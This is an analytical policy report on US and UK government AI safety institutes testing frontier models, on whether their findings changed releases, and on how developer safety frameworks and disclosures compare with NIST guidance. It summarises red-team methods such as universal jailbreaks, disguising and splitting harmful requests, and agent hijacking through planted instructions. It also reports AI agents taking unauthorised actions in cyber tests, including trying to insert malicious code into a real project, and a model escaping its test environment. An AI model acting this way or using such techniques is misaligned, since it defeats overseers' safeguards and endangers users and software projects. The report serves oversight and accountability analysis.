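Time was probably the biggest constraint. The institutes say only that they had access for "a limited period". At about this time, UK AISI described three levels of tests. Light, automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Standard tests, with some manual work, took one to two weeks, and the most thorough ones could take several weeks. The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gave its novices eight weeks, so a study of that kind is unlikely to fit between a company handing over a nearly finished model and launching it.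 UK AISI was considering doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but did not yet know how to tell whether two models were similar enough.

The institutes also did not say in advance what result would have worried them, although US AISI had advised developers to set risk thresholds. They could only compare each model with others. UK AISI hoped to eventually define which results would cross a dangerous threshold, but had only begun that work. Without one, the institutes could tell from o1's 45% score on Cybench that it was better than its rivals at a set of puzzles, but they could not tell whether it was too dangerous to release.

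In both technical reports, the US and UK institutes told readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested a narrow range of abilities in an unfinished version of each model, using methods that were still changing, and the danger also depended on factors they had not examined. UK AISI thought the science was too new for any independent tester to certify a model as safe.

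## Did the government's findings change models or releases?

Government testers have found flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic then fixed, and one finding led Anthropic to redesign a safeguard. There is much less evidence that the tests affected releases. Neither company seems to have said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a launch because of a test under the agreements. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which could choose what to report, and much of it concerns the British institute rather than the American one.

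### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Before Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, US AISI and UK AISI told the company that they could routinely get past the safeguards they had tested. In most cases, US AISI needed only publicly available *jailbreaks*, ways of wording a request so that a model answers when it should refuse. Anthropic released the model anyway and doesn't seem to have said whether it changed anything in response.

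The Center for AI Policy found this alarming, especially because the same model could sometimes interpret DNA and protein sequences better than experts when given software tools. It argued that in any other industry, a company whose main product failed key safety tests would recall it and significantly delay future versions. It asked Congress to formally authorise the institute so that its work could continue.

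In their summary of the tests, the institutes pointed out that developers have other protections against misuse besides built-in safeguards, so the results alone could not determine the model's risks. The institutes added that developers and countries disagree about which requests are harmful.

The comparison with other industries is only partly fair, because Sonnet probably added little to what people could already do with competing models. But a company could make that argument for every release as long as its competitors' safeguards were equally weak. The institutes' answer is also incomplete, because they do not seem to have published any tests of Anthropic's other protections.

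### Repairing flaws

The best documented fix under the American agreements was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer to carry out tasks for its user. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version in July 2025. It found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

CAISI's staff at first thought that the product's other protections made these flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a skilled attacker control the computers available to the agent during that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. CAISI reported the problem immediately,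 and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

This shows that government testers could find something OpenAI had missed and get it fixed quickly. But the public already had the product, so it was not a success for testing before release. The fix may also have been unusually fast because CAISI's attack relied on two ordinary software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic has noted are easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

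UK AISI worked with OpenAI on the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. The work began in May 2025 and was still under way when OpenAI launched the agent that July and GPT-5 a month later. UK AISI attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week.

UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI writes that some led to product changes, some to better enforcement of its policies, and some to further training of its misuse classifiers. In one group of cases, harmful material could enter or leave the product without triggering any check, and OpenAI changed the configuration to prevent this.

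UK AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing an attack that worked on many different requests took sophisticated techniques and set off many alerts. OpenAI would probably notice a real attacker doing this and ban them. UK AISI's testers could continue only because OpenAI had switched off the banning system for them.

### Redesigning a safeguard

Anthropic made a more fundamental change. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* try to detect and block jailbreaks. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models' release, and kept testing after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several kinds of weakness, including that testers fooled early classifiers with misleading text or by disguising harmful requests and splitting them into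 innocent-looking parts.

Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually. But one attack was a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on many different harmful requests. It hid the requests in a way the classifiers could not detect. Anthropic decided a patch was not enough and restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness.

This is probably the most important documented effect of the tests, because a better design, unlike a patch for a known attack, may also stop attacks that nobody has tried yet. But Anthropic did not report how well the safeguards worked before and after the change, how long the change took, or which institute found the jailbreak. When it published the account, Anthropic was still using another universal jailbreak, which the testers had developed with an automated system, to improve its defences.

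NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements", but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. A New York University researcher interviewed for CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* thought commercial models were becoming harder to jailbreak with each release. That fits the companies' accounts but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from government testing.

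### What the testers had access to

Both companies gave testers access to unreleased safeguards, internal policy documents and versions of their models with guardrails removed. Anthropic also let them see the scores its classifiers gave each attack, so they could tell whether they were getting closer to one that worked. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and turn off individual protections to test the others separately. UK AISI confirms in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and says this access made its work possible.

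OpenAI pointed out that real attackers have none of this help, and some of the flaws would have been much harder to find without it. The products were therefore less exposed than the number of vulnerabilities suggests. Still, the draft guidance had recommended this kind of help to make up for a red team's limited time.

### Was there enough time?

In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied for the test, including when the model was acting as an agent.

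OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the testers could not check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI's safety advisers judged the protections sufficient, and the company released the model. The final version blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks from a separate set of outside tests, but that is not evidence that it would have stopped UK AISI's attack.

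UK AISI had similar success with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the model's documentation as reporting that UK AISI jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and in longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic later wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model, so UK AISI's jailbreak was presumably narrower.

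A short testing period before launch can thus be long enough to find a flaw but too short to fix it and test the fix. Trump's June 2026 order asks companies to give the government 30 days, which could allow a second round of testing, but only if the testers receive the safeguards early and the company has time to fix them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded that continuing work with testers is more useful than a single evaluation. This is probably true for finding and fixing flaws. But OpenAI did not tie its work with UK AISI to a particular launch, so there was no obvious point at which a bad result would delay a release.

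The British institute has since lost some of its early access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that both companies would withhold new models from the institute. UK AISI could still find flaws after a launch, but users might already be exposed to them by then.

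Weeks before the release of Mythos 5.1, UK AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs. Mythos 5, the previous model, took 17 of them. In one case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project. UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it found no real-world harm.

Anthropic responded by pausing some outside cyber tests and tightening containment and monitoring. In Anthropic's later simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Ticong does not attribute the improvement to UK AISI's findings. Anthropic cautioned that the simulations do not predict how the model will behave in real use.

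### Changing a release

CAISI's testing came closest to affecting a release after the government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after their launch. Amazon researchers, not CAISI, had found the problem. They bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, which would make the marginal risk small. CNAS, writing before the dispute ended, considered the problem's severity unresolved.

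Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Tom's Hardware reported that this review took place before the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

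CAISI's results probably helped the model return, though it is impossible to tell how much weight officials gave them. Anthropic then promised to expand the government's early access to certain new models and their safeguards, and to have its own staff help the testers. It did not promise to postpone a launch if the testers found something serious.

The government also changed how OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that month. OpenAI at first offered the model only to a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request, according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). Sam Altman reportedly told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) also gives security concerns as the reason. It is unclear whether a test result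 prompted the request or officials were being cautious about a powerful new model.

In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. AP (2026) reported that the tests had revealed worrying autonomous behaviour and that OpenAI wanted stronger protections. That November, Anthropic also decided for itself to delay its next frontier model by six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January.

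These decisions show that developers will sometimes hold back a model for safety reasons. OpenAI had a standard for Astra and the authority to enforce it, while the US AI Safety Institute had neither when it tested Sonnet and o1. Government findings may have influenced other launches without the public knowing, because a company has little reason to announce that officials found a serious problem in its model.

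### More than 40 evaluations, few known outcomes

NIST did not say how many of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 had uncovered a problem or led to a change. Only two pieces of CAISI's work up to then seem to have public accounts of how the developer responded: its attack on ChatGPT Agent and its tests of Anthropic's classifiers. The 2024 reports on Sonnet and o1 give results but do not describe the companies' responses.

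The two known responses may not be typical, since companies are more likely to publicise a flaw they have fixed than one they haven't. Some of the other evaluations may have found nothing to fix, particularly if they measured only what a model could do, and others may have led to fixes that nobody announced. ABC News reported that the American center had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

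## Did developers' safety frameworks and evaluations follow the guidance?

The frameworks mostly predated the guidance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one by May 2024, and together these frameworks already included most of the main practices that the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended that July. The companies have since revised their frameworks several times, in some cases moving closer to the guidance and in others further from it. They mostly gave reasons other than the guidance for these changes.

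Eight practices from the July 2024 draft make a reasonable test of whether developers followed the guidance: threat profiles, risk thresholds, forecasts before training, security against theft, tests with safeguards removed, independent red teams, evidence that safeguards work, and a margin of safety. Comparing documents shows who wrote a practice down first, but not why a company later changed its mind. A company may also test more or less carefully than its framework promises. Anthropic is the easiest developer to follow because it logs changes to its framework. In early December 2026, it still listed the July 2026 version as current.

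### What the institute took from the companies

The first practice in the draft is to keep a list of threat profiles, for which the U.S. AI Safety Institute cites the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a startup that builds AI for programming (endnote 18). On monitoring for misuse, it cites policies that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others wrote for the 2023 British summit. On reporting test results, it cites documents that Anthropic and OpenAI had released with their models. The institute was partly writing down what leading developers already did, which is normal for a standards agency that wants companies to agree on common methods.

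Similar ideas in Anthropic's first policy and the institute's draft may have a common origin, rather than one having copied the other. Anthropic (2023) credited the idea behind its policy to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, now called METR. Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024, three months before it published the draft.

### Threat profiles and thresholds

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to work with outside biosecurity experts to identify how someone might misuse a model to make biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came closer to the institute's later format because its "medium" and "high" risk levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons each specified a kind of attacker, a capability and a malicious task. A model reached "medium" if it meaningfully helped existing experts create a known threat, and "high"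 if it did the same for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course. Google DeepMind set critical levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI policies.

Anthropic's next version looks more like the draft. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required staff to map likely combinations of attackers, methods of attack, "model capability bottlenecks" and types of harm, and to make a compelling case that they had not left out any threat that posed a substantial risk. The institute had similarly suggested that a developer record how it judged that its profiles had "adequate coverage". Anthropic's revision took effect 81 days after the draft came out and less than seven weeks after the company signed its testing agreement,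 so its staff could have borrowed the idea. But Anthropic said that its new assessment process was inspired by safety cases, whose writers also have to show that they have considered the important dangers.

The companies' thresholds mostly described what a model could do. They did not adopt the institute's original kind of threshold, a limit on the *risk* of misuse. Researchers had already proposed numerical limits on risk. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compared Anthropic's September 2023 policy with British government guidance from the following month, suggested setting the threshold for one Anthropic safety level at a hundredth of the threshold for the next. If a company chose an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 for the higher level, the lower one would begin at 1 in a million. Anthropic did not add such figures in 2024 or 2026.

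On matching safeguards to dangerous capabilities, the institute's guidance moved closer to developers' frameworks rather than the reverse. In October 2024, Anthropic paired each "Capability Threshold" with "Required Safeguards". Three months later, the institute's second draft replaced risk thresholds with advice to match dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic's example may not have been the reason, since Schuett and colleagues had recommended this change in their comments on the first draft.

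Anthropic was also stricter than the institute about what to compare a model with. In 2023 it excluded other companies' language models from its baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom", and in 2024 it compared the help a model gave with weapons to what online resources offered in 2023. Under the institute's second draft, the baseline can rise with each new model on the market.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) loosened this somewhat. The company still promises to assess absolute risk, but it may justify going ahead partly by citing the risks that competitors' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role, both the company's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report containing it.

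### Forecasts and the margin of safety

Anthropic and OpenAI both had written plans to forecast a model's capabilities or risks before the institute recommended doing so. In 2023 Anthropic promised to forecast capabilities "prior to each training run", including how likely the model was to reach the next safety level. These forecasts were not binding and were meant to inform executives and the board. OpenAI planned to forecast risks early enough to prepare security and safeguards.

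In October 2024, Anthropic replaced forecasts made before training with informal ones, made during testing, of how much a model's results might improve before the next round of tests. These help a company judge how long a test result will hold, but they come too late to help it decide whether to train the model. Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires neither kind of forecast.

The margin of safety has a similar history. Anthropic's 2023 version was unusually precise and used *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The company would test for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute grew fourfold. It designed the tests to raise an alarm when a model still had only a sixth of the effective compute that would worry the company.

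If the dangerous level were 600 units of effective compute, the test would trigger a warning at 100. A model that just passed the test at 99 units could grow to 396 before the next one, still well below 600. The margin was larger than the gap between tests, so a model should not have been able to cross the dangerous level unnoticed, provided Anthropic knew roughly where that level was.

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin because it judged the science of testing too immature to determine how large the margin should be. It still asked staff to leave some room for improvements in the months after a test, but gave no number. Less than three months earlier, the institute had recommended a margin of safety, also without a number. This made Anthropic's rule vaguer and closer to the institute's, but Anthropic attributed the change to its own experience.

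Google DeepMind later extended its version of this practice. Google DeepMind (2025) described "early-warning evaluations" and said it continued to apply precautions before a model reached a critical level. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, these levels trigger assessment and mitigation once a risk is significant but not yet critical.

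### Security against theft

The institute advised developers to give more dangerous models stronger protection, and all three companies had included security in their first frameworks. Anthropic's 2023 goal for its next level was that "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and that even governments could do so only at significant expense. OpenAI based the strength of its security on how dangerous a model was without safeguards.

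Another likely source of much of the later similarity is a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting model weights. The institute cites the report in its draft. Anthropic consulted the report's authors before it was published and listed it in its October 2024 policy. RAND's security levels also appear in the 2026 frameworks of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Following RAND's report would make a company look much as if it had followed the institute's guidance.

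The institute had told developers to guard against employees who might steal a model, but the companies treated this risk differently. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its current security standard had to withstand. It argued that people trying to make biological weapons were more likely to get around a model's safeguards with a universal jailbreak than by stealing the model, and that few employees could steal one. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added protections against insiders for models with misuse risks. The guidance was probably not the main influence on both companies, since they moved in opposite directions.

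### How developers test their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic were more explicit than the institute about testing models without their safeguards. The institute only implied such tests, by asking developers to assess what an attacker could achieve with a model's weights. In 2023, OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on versions with and without safeguards, including versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. Anthropic warned that year that refusals could hide what a model could do, and in October 2024 it specified tests on "models without safety mechanisms".

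Anthropic's October 2024 policy describes its testing procedure step by step:

1. Staff compare the new model with the last one they tested fully. They run a full assessment if effective compute has grown at least fourfold on the relevant tests, or if six months of other improvements have accumulated.
2. They map the threats, run the tests, and try to get the best performance that a realistic attacker could. They also check whether a poor result reflects the model's ability or a badly designed test.
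3. They write a report arguing that the model is far enough below each dangerous threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision.
4. If staff cannot make a convincing argument, the company treats the model as if it had crossed the threshold and applies stronger safeguards.

The first step resembles the institute's suggestion to reuse an older model's results when a new model is similar. But Anthropic had already used the fourfold rule in 2023. It had also used the idea of running a simple multiple-choice test first and a thorough one only if the model did well, so the institute's advice to start with simple tests was not new to Anthropic.

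Of all Anthropic's changes, one in the second step comes closest to a recommendation in the institute's draft. In 2023 Anthropic considered what a model could do after improvements that cost less than 1% as much as its training. In October 2024 it instead promised to match the effort it expected from potential attackers. In July 2024 the institute had advised developers to allow for any gap between a tester's effort and an attacker's. But Anthropic explained the change by saying that specific methods can become outdated, and experts on testing had discussed this gap before the institute did.

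OpenAI has also acted on uncertain test results. In August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Eleven days later, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. The institute had advised developers to keep refining their thresholds, but OpenAI had an obvious reason of its own to do so.

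### Independent red teams and proof that safeguards work

Anthropic's 2023 policy required "world-class experts" to attack the safeguards of its more dangerous future models, probably for many dozens of hours on each subject. It did not require these experts to come from outside the company. The institute's draft recommended outside experts who were "meaningfully independent". In October 2024, Anthropic did not make outside experts a general requirement for misuse tests, although it expected independent testers to examine its security. It deliberately left open how long a red team should work, what access it should have and what result would count as a pass.

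By 2026 Anthropic relied on several kinds of testing, including rewards for outsiders who found jailbreaks. It also aimed to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026 with an automated system. It compared the system with reward programmes that tested its biological weapons safeguards between April and September. An automated attacker can try far more attacks than a few specialists can in a short visit, but it does not provide the independence the institute wanted.

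Anthropic's 2026 policy promises some outside scrutiny. Reviewers with no financial interest in the company must examine a risk report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information. They judge the company's reasoning and do not have to red-team the model themselves. CAISI and UK AISI have done independent red-teaming for Anthropic and OpenAI, but they did so under agreements with the companies, not because Anthropic's framework required it.

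The companies had also accepted before July 2024 that they needed evidence that safeguards work. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that higher safety levels might require a red team to try and fail, "as opposed to merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". OpenAI's limit on releases applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI also had to judge how well its safeguards worked.

Both companies later described this evidence in more detail. From October 2024, Anthropic's staff had to write a report showing that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risks sufficiently. A review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the new version generally did not say how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards, so it was not much of a commitment.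 In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases, which neither of the institute's drafts had included among its practices.

Anthropic also weakened its 2023 promise to pause training or delay a release whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. In 2026 it turned its most ambitious standards into recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that it could not promise to meet them alone. It feared that if careful companies stopped, the least careful would set the pace. In January 2025 the institute had also softened its advice on stopping, but Anthropic gave competition as the reason for its change.

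### Whom the companies credited

A citation of NIST AI 800-1 would be better evidence of influence than similar wording, but Anthropic does not cite it in either its October 2024 or its July 2026 policy. The 2024 omission is some evidence against influence, because Anthropic was evidently willing to credit NIST. That policy names other NIST documents, including the agency's catalogue of security controls, NIST 800-53. But the misuse guidance was still a draft, and companies may hesitate to cite a text that could change.

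In its 2024 policy, Anthropic credited "emerging government policy proposals in the UK, EU, and US", as well as METR, the White House commitments and the Seoul commitments. The company had used almost the same words about government proposals in September 2023, before the institute's draft existed, so they don't show that it was referring to the draft. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an account of the revision, also credits risk management in other industries and the company's experience of using its first policy.

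Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives a more general acknowledgement, saying that "the broader conversation" about such frameworks informed it. The institute was part of that conversation, but so were METR, other governments and Google DeepMind's competitors.

### Other pressures at the same time

Any change after July 2024 could have had several causes. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, with thresholds for severe risks, before the next summit in February 2025. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols and follow them. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

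There is direct evidence that law influenced OpenAI. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's newer AI transparency law and the EU code. The framework's headings include "Systemic risk identification" and "Systemic risk acceptance determination", which are terms from the EU code, not the institute's guidance. Google DeepMind's September 2025 update, published two months after the code, also describes identifying risks, analysing them and deciding explicitly whether they are acceptable. That sequence is common in risk management, so it is weaker evidence of legal influence than OpenAI's own statement.

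GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A developer that changes its framework to comply with one of these laws may therefore be adopting a stricter version of ideas that it or a competitor wrote down in 2023.

### Developers without a 2024 agreement

Developers without testing agreements also published safety frameworks, which suggests that the agreements were not the main reason for adopting these practices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks, of which only OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute in 2024. The other ten include Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. METR identifies capability thresholds as a common element of these policies.

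Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published the first versions of their frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline. Google DeepMind released its second version on 4 February. This timing fits the Seoul promise much better than the institute's guidance, which had no deadline for developers.

The comparison shows that a company did not need an agreement with the institute to write a safety framework. It can't show that the guidance had no effect, because the draft was public and Meta and xAI could read it too. The companies also differ in size, products and attitudes to open weights. Testing the guidance's effect would require similar developers who had never seen it, and there probably aren't any.

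### The result for each practice

None of the eight practices clearly belongs in the category "adopted later, with evidence of influence".

| Practice | Before July 2024 | Later changes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat profiles | Present in some form at all three companies | Anthropic required a case that it had covered the main threats | Already present; refined without evidence of influence |
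| Risk thresholds | The companies mostly used capability thresholds | The institute also moved to capabilities | Not adopted as first recommended |
| Forecasts before training | Anthropic promised them; OpenAI planned to forecast risks | Anthropic dropped the requirement | Already present, then weakened at Anthropic |
| Security against theft | Present at all three | Anthropic and Google DeepMind referred to RAND's levels | Already present |
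| Tests with safeguards removed | Explicit at OpenAI, implied at Anthropic | Anthropic made them explicit in 2024 but did not specify them in 2026 | Already present |
| Independent red teams | Anthropic required experts, but not outsiders | Anthropic added outside review of some risk reports | Not adopted as a general rule at Anthropic |
| Evidence that safeguards work | Present at Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic added reports and OpenAI added safety cases | Already present; expanded without evidence of influence |
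| Margin of safety | Anthropic had a sixfold margin | Anthropic dropped the number; Google DeepMind added an earlier trigger | Already present at Anthropic; expanded at Google DeepMind without evidence of influence |

The clearest trace of the institute is in a footnote to Anthropic's October 2024 policy, on a subject outside these eight practices. Anthropic kept a confidential list of the weapons-related abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and it planned to share it with "AI Safety Institutes". It also promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than its standard protections. Neither promise appears in the 2023 policy, which predates the institute, or in the July 2026 version.

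## What did developers and the government disclose?

Developers have published much more about their own safety tests than about the government's. The U.S. AI Safety Institute published full technical reports on two American models, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, after testing them in late 2024. It does not seem to have published another report on an unreleased American model since, and its later public evaluations have mostly covered Chinese models. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told the office, by then renamed CAISI, to stop publishing its assessments of leading models, although it kept publishing reports on Chinese models.

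### Naming the testers without the results

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, which accompanied the upgraded Sonnet in October 2024, lists the American and British institutes as joint testers of the model before its release. It also lists METR, which made its own assessment. The addendum introduces a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but mentions no government testing of it. Anthropic does not seem to have reported what the institutes tested Sonnet for, what access they had, what they found, or whether the company changed anything as a result.

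OpenAI (2024) disclosed about as much as Anthropic in its o1 system card that December. It wrote that the two institutes had evaluated a version of the model but that their evaluations were "not included in this report". Both companies introduced the testing with the words "as part of our continued effort to partner with external experts". They may have agreed the wording with the institutes, or OpenAI may have reused Anthropic's.

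Both companies gave far more detail about their own tests. OpenAI, for instance, used another model to search for deception in o1-preview's answers to about 100,000 artificial prompts. This monitor flagged 180 answers, or 0.17%. OpenAI published the number in each category, some examples, and the monitor's 92% accuracy on a small test set.

Anthropic's published results for the new Sonnet were mixed. In one test, the model correctly refused 89.2% of toxic requests, down from 96.4% for the June version, but it also wrongly refused fewer harmless ones (5.3%, down from 11%). Anthropic's red team, which covered 14 policy areas in six languages, found slightly less harm overall than with the June version. The government testers could routinely get around the new model's safeguards. These findings are compatible, because a model can give fewer harmful answers than its predecessor and still be vulnerable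 to jailbreaks. But someone who read only Anthropic's document would have been more reassured than someone who also read the government's.

OpenAI's decision to leave the government's results out of the system card was defensible, since the institutes published their own reports and a company summarising its examiner's findings may be tempted to pick the flattering ones. But OpenAI described the results of its other external red-teaming in the same card, so it had no general objection to reporting outsiders' findings.

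In its July 2024 draft guidance, the institute advised developers to publish the methods and results of their pre-deployment tests. The companies did this reasonably well for their own tests, but the public had to rely on the government for information about the government's tests of these two models.

### Findings in later system cards

By 2026 developers were including some government findings in the documents they published with new models, though the clearest examples come from the UK government. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card disclosed UK AISI's universal jailbreak, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5 reported that UK AISI had jailbroken that model.

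OpenAI's account of GPT-5.5 is particularly useful because it covers what was tested, how much effort the test involved, what the result was and how the company responded. OpenAI also made the unflattering admission that UK AISI had not been able to check the final safeguards, which is much more informative than a list of testers.

The fullest company accounts of CAISI's work appeared in separate posts in 2025, after the products had launched. OpenAI described the attack on ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic described the tests of its classifiers. Unlike a system card written for launch day, such posts can cover work that continues after a release, but companies can choose whether to write them.

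### Reporting incidents

The institute's draft also advised developers to report misuse to AI incident databases, and let each developer decide which events to report. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, defines incident *reporting* more strictly, as formally notifying a designated government body. It defines information *sharing* as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Under these definitions, a developer could follow the draft's advice without ever making an incident report.

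Developers disclose some incidents voluntarily. In 2026, Anthropic revealed an AI hacking incident that CBS News described as the fourth of its kind. Third parties disclosed others. UK AISI published an account of AI agents taking unauthorised actions during its tests, and an outside researcher reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet.

Several of the most prominent incidents of 2026 involved agents doing things nobody had asked them to do. The draft covers deliberate misuse, so a developer could follow its incident practice fully without reporting any of these incidents.

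### What the government published

The 2024 reports on Sonnet and o1 set a high standard for disclosure. The institutes named every model they compared, gave results for individual challenges and acknowledged flaws in their data. Outsiders could therefore check the work and find errors, such as the two conflicting figures for o1's score on apprentice-level hacking challenges.

CAISI later published evaluations of Chinese models. In September 2025, it found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned that censorship in the models might pose risks. That November, it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but behind the leading American ones. In May 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

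CAISI makes such estimates by scoring models on a common scale. Its method draws on item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability from questions of varying difficulty. A 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if the weaker model has an even chance, the stronger one should solve it about ten times in eleven. CAISI can then check when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score.

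The center has also kept publishing advice on testing. NIST's list of its publications includes a document on the statistics of AI evaluations, another on monitoring AI systems after release, and the November 2026 draft on measuring uplift, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. But the center does not seem to have published a report devoted to a named American model since the one on o1. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so the public has seen the results of only a small share of them.

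The scarcity of reports on American models therefore began well before June 2026, and the White House's instruction cannot be its only cause.

### The June 2026 instruction

On 9 June 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, attributes the story to several people familiar with the matter. Miller (2026), in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as the official who gave the instruction.

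A week earlier, Trump had signed his executive order on advanced AI, which calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agencies responsible for it are the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department, the federal cybersecurity agency, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The Service does not list NIST, although NIST has a part in a separate framework for companies to disclose their models. The order also lets the NSA's director decide when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers, whereas NIST used to publish this kind of information.

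Officials gave national security as the reason, but they do not seem to have explained publicly how the reports endangered it. Criminals could learn from a report which model is unusually good at writing working exploits, and a description of how the testers got the best results from it might help criminals get them too.

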